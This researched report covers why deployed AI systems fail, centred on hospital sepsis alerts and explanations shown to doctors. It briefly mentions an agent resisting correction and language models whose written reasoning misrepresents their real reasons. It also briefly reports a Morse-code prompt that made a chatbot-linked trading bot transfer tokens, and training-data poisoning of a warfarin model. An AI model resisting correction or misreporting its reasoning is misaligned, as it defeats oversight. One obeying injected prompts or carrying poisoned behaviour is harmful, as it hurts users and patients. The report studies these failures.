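# Why AI systems fail in deployment: user mistrust, unknown input-output relations, adversarial action and unsafe control of heavy machinery

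## Four ways deployed AI fails and the remedies proposed

Machine-learning systems are programs that derive their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Developers give a model many past cases, usually with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. The model becomes part of a deployed system when an organisation puts it to work. The deployed system also includes the software, people and machinery through which the model affects the world. In a hospital that uses a model to warn of infections, these include the patient records, the alert on the nurse's screen and the nurse.

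Before release, developers test a model on cases they kept out of training. A high score means that the model works on new cases of the same kind, but the data it receives in use may differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a study of AI products that did not work, gives the example of image classifiers built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers often test such models on artificially distorted pictures, yet the models still make errors when lighting or pose changes in real pictures. Users can also cause the shift. Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.

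*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, distinguishes distribution shift from incomplete testing, in which developers never try the system under the realistic conditions it is meant for. Distribution shift can cause failures even when developers test carefully, because conditions may change after the test.

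A test score also describes only the model. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, noted that developers could measure each part of an AI system but had no good way to measure what the whole system did for its users. Chicago's gunfire detector, ShotSpotter, had effects that no test of the detector alone would have revealed. According to an evaluation cited in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the detector led to about 70 police dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest.

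### Four causes and their usual remedies

Many recorded failures of deployed AI have at least one of four causes: people do not trust the system enough to use it, nobody knows what its outputs depend on, someone attacks it, or it unsafely controls a machine heavy enough to injure people.

People may ignore an AI system that works because they mistrust it. Hospital staff who have seen too many false alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, stop heeding the correct ones. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes how people who underestimate a system's accuracy avoid it and rely on their own judgement. The usual remedy is explainability, meaning methods that tell a person why a model gave an output or what it generally relies on. Gadepally and colleagues call this a key part of gaining trust, but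 *Trust in AI* (2024), a survey of the research, reports findings that accuracy increases users' trust more than explainability does. Raji and colleagues argue that guidelines asking the public to trust AI put the burden on people, when institutions ought to make their systems reliable first. Mistrust is therefore a failure only when the system is better than its users believe.

A deployed model can also fail because nobody knows its input-output relation, the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Experts wrote the rules of older "expert systems" by hand, so the software could list the ones it had applied. Nobody has written down the rule for a learned model such as a neural network, which combines thousands of features in ways its designers cannot read from the model. They may therefore not notice that it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training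 data but has no stable connection with it. Some chest X-ray models, for example, learned to recognise the hospital that took the picture instead of the disease.

Explainability is the usual remedy here too, this time for the engineer who wants to find the fault. Gadepally and colleagues describe one method, which is to collect a network's inputs and outputs, train a decision tree on them, and read the tree. A person can follow the tree because it is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. However, it only approximates the network and may leave out the quirk that causes the failure. The second remedy is therefore wider testing, on data from other hospitals, cities or seasons. This requires no insight into the model, but it covers only the conditions that someone thought to try.

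An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses in order to make a model fail. According to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, an X user reportedly sent a Morse code prompt in May 2026 that induced a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Ordinary computer security offers limited help against attacks on AI systems, because seven of the eleven kinds that Siva Kumar and colleagues list involve no breach of access in the traditional sense. The attacker sends queries or data just as a legitimate user would. One of these seven is poisoning, the corruption of training data. In an experiment on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, researchers changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients by making 8% of the training data malicious.

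Developers defend against attacks with robust training and red teaming. Robust training involves searching for inputs on which the current model fails, adding them to the training data with the correct answers, and repeating the process. Red teaming involves organised attempts by testers to break the system before, or while, others do. Both methods deal best with attacks that someone has already imagined. Hoffmann notes that a defence against one attack often fails against others of the same class. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) says that red teaming is good at finding rare and serious weaknesses but is expensive and may miss whole classes of risk.

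Mistakes are more harmful when AI controls heavy machinery. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software delayed braking. The proposed remedy is to set a high decision threshold, which is the score or probability above which a system acts, so that a machine does not act on weak evidence. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019), another Lincoln Laboratory study, proposes leaving a decision to the machine when confidence in it is high and the consequences of a mistake are low, and giving people the decisions that could lead to deaths. The study nevertheless groups driverless cars with advertising among the low-consequence uses suited to automation, while acknowledging the Uber crash a few lines later.

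### Measuring performance

To test a remedy, one has to measure the system before and after applying it. Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is a poor measure when the system is meant to detect something rare. If 2 patients in 100 have a disease, a program that diagnoses no one is 98% accurate.

Sensitivity and specificity keep the two kinds of mistake apart. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A nurse who hears an alarm, though, wants to know how likely the alarm is to be right. The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct:

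PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of real cases among everyone the system examines. Computer scientists usually call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall". Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and let it examine 10,000 patients:

| Patients who have the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
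|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 200 | 180 | 980 | 16% |

The model is the same in every row. If its developers tested it on a set in which half the patients were ill, nine in ten of its alarms were correct. On a ward where 2% are ill, staff get more than five false alarms for each correct one. A change in prevalence is a distribution shift, and it can teach staff to ignore a model that had excellent test results.

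Researchers often report a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing models because it depends on neither the threshold nor the prevalence. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

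AUC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of illness, about 20 of them turn out to be ill. Suppose a programming error halves every probability. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 40% is now given a risk of 20%, and a system set to raise an alarm at 30% does not alert anyone.

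The choice of threshold can matter as much as the model. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress at its default setting. The service falsely matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon's sales material had used 80% or 85%, and that the advice to use a higher threshold appeared in manuals that users did not read.

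If the costs of the two mistakes are known, the best threshold follows from them. Let p be the probability of harm, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing:

Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false alarm

Expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss, which rearranges to **p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)**

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, a car should brake as soon as it estimates the probability of a collision at more than 1%. In practice, failing to brake for a pedestrian is far worse than that, so the threshold should be lower.

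A low threshold for braking is consistent with the advice to give heavy machinery high thresholds, because that advice is safe only for decisions to move the machine. A 1% threshold for braking amounts to a 99% threshold for driving on, so the car keeps moving only while the estimated probability that the road is clear is at least 99%. A high threshold for braking would prevent some needless stops but cause more collisions.

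The formula has three weaknesses. It needs a calibrated p; with the halved probabilities above, the system would not act until the real risk was twice the intended threshold. It also assumes that a correct intervention does no harm, although hard braking can hurt passengers even when it is justified. Counting that harm raises the threshold somewhat. The most awkward problem is that the harm from a false alarm is not fixed. Each one may make staff less willing to respond to the next, so a very low threshold, chosen to miss nothing, can create the mistrust that makes the system fail.

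### Other taxonomies, and what the four causes leave out

No classification of AI failures has become standard. Siva Kumar and colleagues sort failures by intent, listing eleven attacks and six unintentional failures, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional failures include distribution shift and incomplete testing.

Raji and colleagues built their categories from a repository of more than 800 incidents. They kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. These categories cover more than the paper's best-known theme, systems that never worked at all, but that theme shows a gap in this report's four causes. No explanation, retraining or threshold can make a program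 detect criminality from a face, because, as Raji and colleagues argue, the face contains no such information.

Hoffmann distinguishes six mechanisms of harm. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which comes from a system that works but does not suit its setting. Hoffmann derived the six from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias, played a part in 89 of the 200. In another 48, it was unclear from the public record whether a developer had built the system to do harm or a user had misused it.

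*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, from a search that ended in November 2023, and found eight types of risk. Noise and outliers in data were studied most, followed by lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks, shifting distributions and undesirable behaviour, such as an agent resisting correction. The ranking reflects how often researchers study each risk, which may not match how much harm it causes.

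Of the four causes, only attacks have a category in every one of these schemes. None of the schemes has a category for mistrust or heavy machinery. Leaving out heavy machinery is reasonable, because mass and speed determine how much harm an error does, not whether the model makes one. The same missed detection can mislabel a photograph or kill a pedestrian. The nearest equivalent to a heavy machinery category is the "missing safety features" of Raji and colleagues, which covers failures that engineers could foresee but did not guard against. Their example is a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector, recalled in 2014, that an accidental wave of the hand could switch off.

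The comparison also shows that the four causes leave out some failures, such as those where designers give a system the wrong objective and it does what they asked. Starbucks, for example, used a scheduling program that fitted shifts to predicted customer traffic. It saved the company money but, by Hoffmann's account, left workers with unstable hours and short notice of their shifts. The four causes also leave out misuse, such as when someone uses a working voice generator to imitate a celebrity for an abusive prank.

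The third omission is excessive trust, the opposite of mistrust. It usually leads to over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A remedy for one failure may worsen another, because explanations, which developers add to build confidence, have made users' biases worse in some studies.

A single incident can also fall under several headings, as a British visa scandal did. ETS, which ran an English test for visa applicants, used voice recognition to catch people who had sat the test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid, and they still agreed that 58% of more than 58,000 tests were invalid. The Home Office then began cancelling visas. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure, because the system put catching cheats far ahead of protecting the innocent.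 Hoffmann treats it as a failure of human oversight, because the reviewers let an absurd result through. It was arguably also a case of an unknown input-output relation, because experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

Much of what researchers know about AI failures in use comes from public incident databases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and its numbering reached 1,618 with the batch for May to July 2026. Such databases are useful for proving that a kind of failure happens and for tracing how it came about. Hoffmann found at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition, and many cases in which the system at fault was simple and single-purpose, which suggests that less capable systems need monitoring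 too.

They are much worse at showing how often anything happens. The database relies on journalists, so it favours striking stories and topics already in the news. Harms that build up slowly, such as the effect of over-reliance on pupils' learning, rarely appear because no single event marks them. The editors' interests also affect what is included. Atherton, who compiled the 2026 batch, added 148 incidents. At least 15 were about Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos had prompted a search back through the local press. The same batch includes a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts. Atherton warns readers not to judge how often harms occur from such clusters.

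Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often systems fail. Eighteen entries in that batch concern robots, vehicles and other systems acting in the physical world, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of miles driven or hours worked. Such lists also rarely capture mistrust, because a warning system that staff have quietly stopped using seldom makes the news.

The databases contain the least information about remedies. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 entries, each represented by one media article, from three repositories, and could classify the reported response in 6,893 of them. They did not check whether anyone had carried out the response or whether it had reduced the harm, so a company's promise to fix a fault counts the same as a working repair in their data.

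## Sepsis alarms that hospital staff stopped heeding

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 die, according to official figures cited in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* (Brooks, 2024). Patients need antibiotics quickly, because each hour of delay is associated with a higher risk of death. The early signs, such as a fast heartbeat and shortness of breath, also occur in many other illnesses, so staff can easily miss a case. A program that checks every patient's record around the clock might detect sepsis sooner.

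Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released such a program in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model uses data from a patient's record, including test results and medication, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, a warning appears to the doctor or nurse who has the record open. The model helps only if someone reads the warning and acts on it.

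### Version 1 and the nurses' complaints

The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which is a distribution shift. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but even correct alerts take up staff time on an overstretched ward.

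Complaints about the model also arose outside the pandemic. A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that warnings appeared two or three times a day for a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The nurses wondered each time whether they were failing him.

In June 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff who rechecked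 a patient at every score above 6 would have needed 109 checks to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions in a statement reported by Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that each health system has to set its own threshold, and that the model is meant to find patients whom staff would otherwise miss. But at Michigan, the model flagged patients whom clinicians had missed in only 7% of sepsis cases. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients whom the model missed.

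The results were poor partly because version 1 counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so their suspicion could raise the score. When researchers used only data from before treatment or medical tests began, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar timing problem in two Houston emergency departments, where half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

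### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

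| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1's PPV had been only 7% to 14%. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Its accuracy therefore no longer depended only on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

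Between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The real performance may be somewhat worse than the figures in the table. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis staff did not recognise or treat.

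### How many alerts are false

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model ran silently, so staff did not see its scores, and it had not had any local retraining. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the value Epic suggested for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. The PPV follows from these three figures:

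PPV = (0.62 × 0.033) / [(0.62 × 0.033) + (0.124 × 0.967)] = 0.0205 / 0.1404 ≈ 14.6%

Tuttle and colleagues report 14.5% because they used the unrounded prevalence. In 10,000 hospitalisations, about 330 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 205 of them and miss 125. It would also flag about 1,200 of the 9,670 patients without sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98%.

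This calculation counts each patient once, but nurses see a new score every 15 minutes. So in a second analysis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score of the previous two hours for every hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. In this analysis, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

The first method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alert. It also doesn't count false alerts that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. The second method is closer to what staff experience, although its results depend on the time window chosen. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Local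 retraining of their models may explain part of the difference.

Many hospitals mute further alerts for a patient after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because they found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, however, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. They attribute this to early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and cause the later, correct alert to be muted. The harm would be smaller if the first alert made staff watch the patient more closely, but the simulation cannot show whether it does, because it used data recorded while staff did not see the alerts.

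### What a higher threshold costs

Hospitals can also reduce false alerts by raising the threshold. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, measured the effect on a related Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care. They used records from seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses. Raising the threshold from 41 to 54 cut the share of scores that would trigger an alert from 8.9% to 1.8% and raised the PPV from 6.3% to 14.5%, but sensitivity fell from 51% to 24%.

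The higher threshold also delayed the warnings, cutting the median time between a patient's first alert and the deterioration from 31 hours to one. A sick patient's score tends to climb gradually, so it reaches a higher threshold only when the illness is more obvious and staff may already have noticed it. Raising the threshold to win back the staff's trust may therefore make alerts more often right but less useful.

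The best threshold at one hospital may be a poor choice at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. If Emory had used 14, its staff would have received more false alerts. A score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk, so a hospital cannot apply the cost formula from the previous section directly to the score. Hospitals also retrain the model locally, so the same score comes from a slightly different model at each site.

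Patients also differ between hospitals. Michigan and Oregon, where the AUC was lowest, contributed only large specialist centres, which treat more complicated cases. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. A threshold can also suit some patients in a hospital and not others. In the Boston study, a threshold of 25 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients under 34 who did not have sepsis, but 32% of those over 69. A hospital can avoid the worst surprises by first running the model on its own patients without showing staff its alerts, as the Boston hospitals did, and checking again when the mix of patients changes.

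### Alert fatigue and the 13% figure

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts, including correct ones, because they receive so many. For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. One described repeatedly clicking "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen. A nurse believed that the hospital had withdrawn an earlier sepsis alert because it went off so often and was not always accurate.

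Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe cites Edelson and colleagues, but their article does not contain the figure, and the sepsis model is not among the six scores they compared.

The figure appears to come from a November 2024 webinar in which Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health and a co-author of the Edelson article, presented the health system's own data. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), the Epic Sepsis Model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts. AgileMD makes eCART, which Yale was using by the time of the webinar. The company also sponsored the webinar and determined its content, according to the Sepsis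 Alliance's page for the *AgileMD Sponsored Webinar*.

The number may well be right, since 140,000 alerts is about 460 a day, but it is a hospital's internal figure presented at a competitor's event. Staff also did not necessarily ignore the other 87%, because a doctor who is already treating a patient for sepsis has little reason to acknowledge an alert about it.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a much better reception. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams et al., 2021) followed the system at five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS flagged 6.7% of 469,419 encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases. A doctor or other senior clinician entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged patients, and did so within three hours for 73% of all flagged patients.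 Users of earlier systems had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

This 89% is not directly comparable with Yale's 13%, because the Hopkins researchers counted a patient as evaluated if a clinician responded at any time, while the Yale figure seems to count every firing separately. TREWS's alerts were about as precise as those of Epic's version 2 in Oregon and at Emory. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated, but by the Hopkins researchers' own later criteria only about 25% of flagged patients had it. TREWS caught 82% of cases, compared with 60% for version 2, though the studies defined sepsis differently.

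The system's design probably helped. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital where the system waited for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. Clinicians had asked for this so they could check a warning at the bedside, though it meant losing some lead time. The software also allowed for chronic illnesses that can look like sepsis. It replaced a simpler alert that, according to staff, kept going off for the same patient after they had ruled sepsis out.

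The interviewees said they came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads also mattered, as did studies of its accuracy. The interviewees could question the developers and ask for changes to the alert's sensitivity. Few understood how the model worked, and most did not think an explanation of its calculations would change their decisions. Some worried about over-reliance, and one had seen colleagues stop assessing patients and let a tool tell them what to do. All 20 worked at one hospital where the system was already popular, so the interviews cannot show what would persuade staff who had rejected it.

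The data from all five hospitals also contain a direct sign of alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate a sepsis patient's alert in time when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, even though they generally liked the system.

### Whether the alerts save lives

In a companion study of TREWS, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) examined 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, although Mirugwe calls the study a trial.

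The two groups differed in ways that could affect survival. Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms or had other severe acute problems, or when the alert came in the evening or at night. Some of these patients were harder to diagnose and more likely to die whatever the software did. Slow responses may also have come from overstretched staff, who would have been slower with everything else. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospital recorded. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison could not show what would have happened without TREWS.

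In SCREEN, a randomised trial on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, software calculated sepsis alerts for every patient but at first hid them from staff. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how the wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. Among 60,055 patients, significantly fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Staff who saw an alert were also more likely to test the patient's blood for lactate and order fluids, which suggests that they acted on it.

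The SCREEN trial is good evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives, but its alert used qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, rather than a learned model. The trial also ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, when some wards began treating different types of patients.

There is less randomised evidence for machine learning. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one centre in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is encouraging, but faster treatment does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a pooled analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts of various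 kinds, though any non-randomised studies in the pool could have biased that result.

### Warranted mistrust and algorithm aversion

Staff who ignore alerts may be acting rationally, though people do sometimes reject a model that forecasts better than a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this bias "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

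The nurses at Michigan, by contrast, had good reason to mistrust the system. Version 1 missed most sepsis cases, many of which clinicians caught without it, and it often reacted to decisions that doctors had already made. Training staff to respond to every alert would have wasted their time.

It is harder to judge whether staff are wrong to ignore version 2. Most of its alerts are false, but in the Boston study a flagged patient had a 14.5% chance of sepsis, compared with 1.5% for a patient without a flag. If checking takes two minutes and a missed case may be fatal, ignoring the alert would be a mistake. If a ward gets 24 false alerts for each true one and every check takes half an hour, staff may do more good by attending to other patients. Researchers could call this behaviour algorithm aversion only if they showed that patients do better when staff follow the alerts than when they rely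 on their own judgement. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that the Epic model's effect on deaths still needs study.

Clinicians at Hopkins rejected 62% of the alerts they evaluated but kept responding, which suggests that seeing errors does not always discourage people. Those who had recently dealt with an alert were 22% more likely than others to evaluate the next one in time, although they may have been the ones who liked the system from the start.

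## Explanations shown to doctors who use AI

Developers often add explanations to overcome doctors' mistrust of AI, although most of the TREWS users in the Johns Hopkins interviews did not expect an explanation to change their decisions. An explanation could make doctors more willing to accept any output from a system. This would help if they had been ignoring a good system, but it would also increase over-reliance. To avoid that, doctors have to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

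### What the doctor sees

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In 37 of them, the explanation showed which parts of the input had most influenced the output. For a patient's record, the explanation is usually a list of features with a number beside each one. SHAP, a popular method, calculates these numbers using Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

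Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two features, fever and low blood oxygen:

| | Normal oxygen | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 10% | 30% |
| Fever | 20% | 60% |

A patient with both signs has a risk of 60%, 50 points higher than a patient with neither. To divide the 50 points between the signs, the method adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Fever adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 30 points if it comes after low oxygen (from 30% to 60%). Low oxygen adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after fever.

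Fever: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

Low oxygen: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points

The doctor sees "low oxygen +30, fever +20". These numbers show how much weight the model gives each sign, which may differ from how much the sign matters medically. If the model gives fever too much weight, the list still shows +20, and the doctor needs medical knowledge to realise that this is too high.

A heat map colours the areas of an image that most influenced the model's output, but doesn't show which features in those areas mattered. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, warn that this invites confirmation bias. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the coloured part of a mole will assume that the model used it, when the model may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

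Other explanations avoid this problem by naming the medical signs the model detected or showing similar past cases. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If the pneumonia model raises an alarm at 50% risk, a counterfactual for the patient above is that her predicted risk would have been 20%, too low for an alarm, if her oxygen had been normal.

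Language models can also give a ranked list of possible diagnoses or write out their reasoning step by step. Written reasoning is easy to follow, but it can misrepresent the real reasons for a model's prediction, as Turpin found in research cited by Atf and Lewis (2025) in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*

### Diagnoses with and without explanations

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare AI advice that includes the explanation with the same advice without it. Many studies instead compare explained advice with no AI at all. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6% when they saw diagnoses and written reasoning from the language model DeepSeek-R1, but the diagnoses alone might have produced the whole improvement.

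Chanda, Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of an AI's diagnosis separately from the effect of its explanation. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named signs that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

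The clinicians' confidence and trust changed much more. With explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%. Their trust did not rise with the AI's certainty, even though the display showed it. The average trust score was 6.95 when the AI's certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low.

A second experiment had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant but amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

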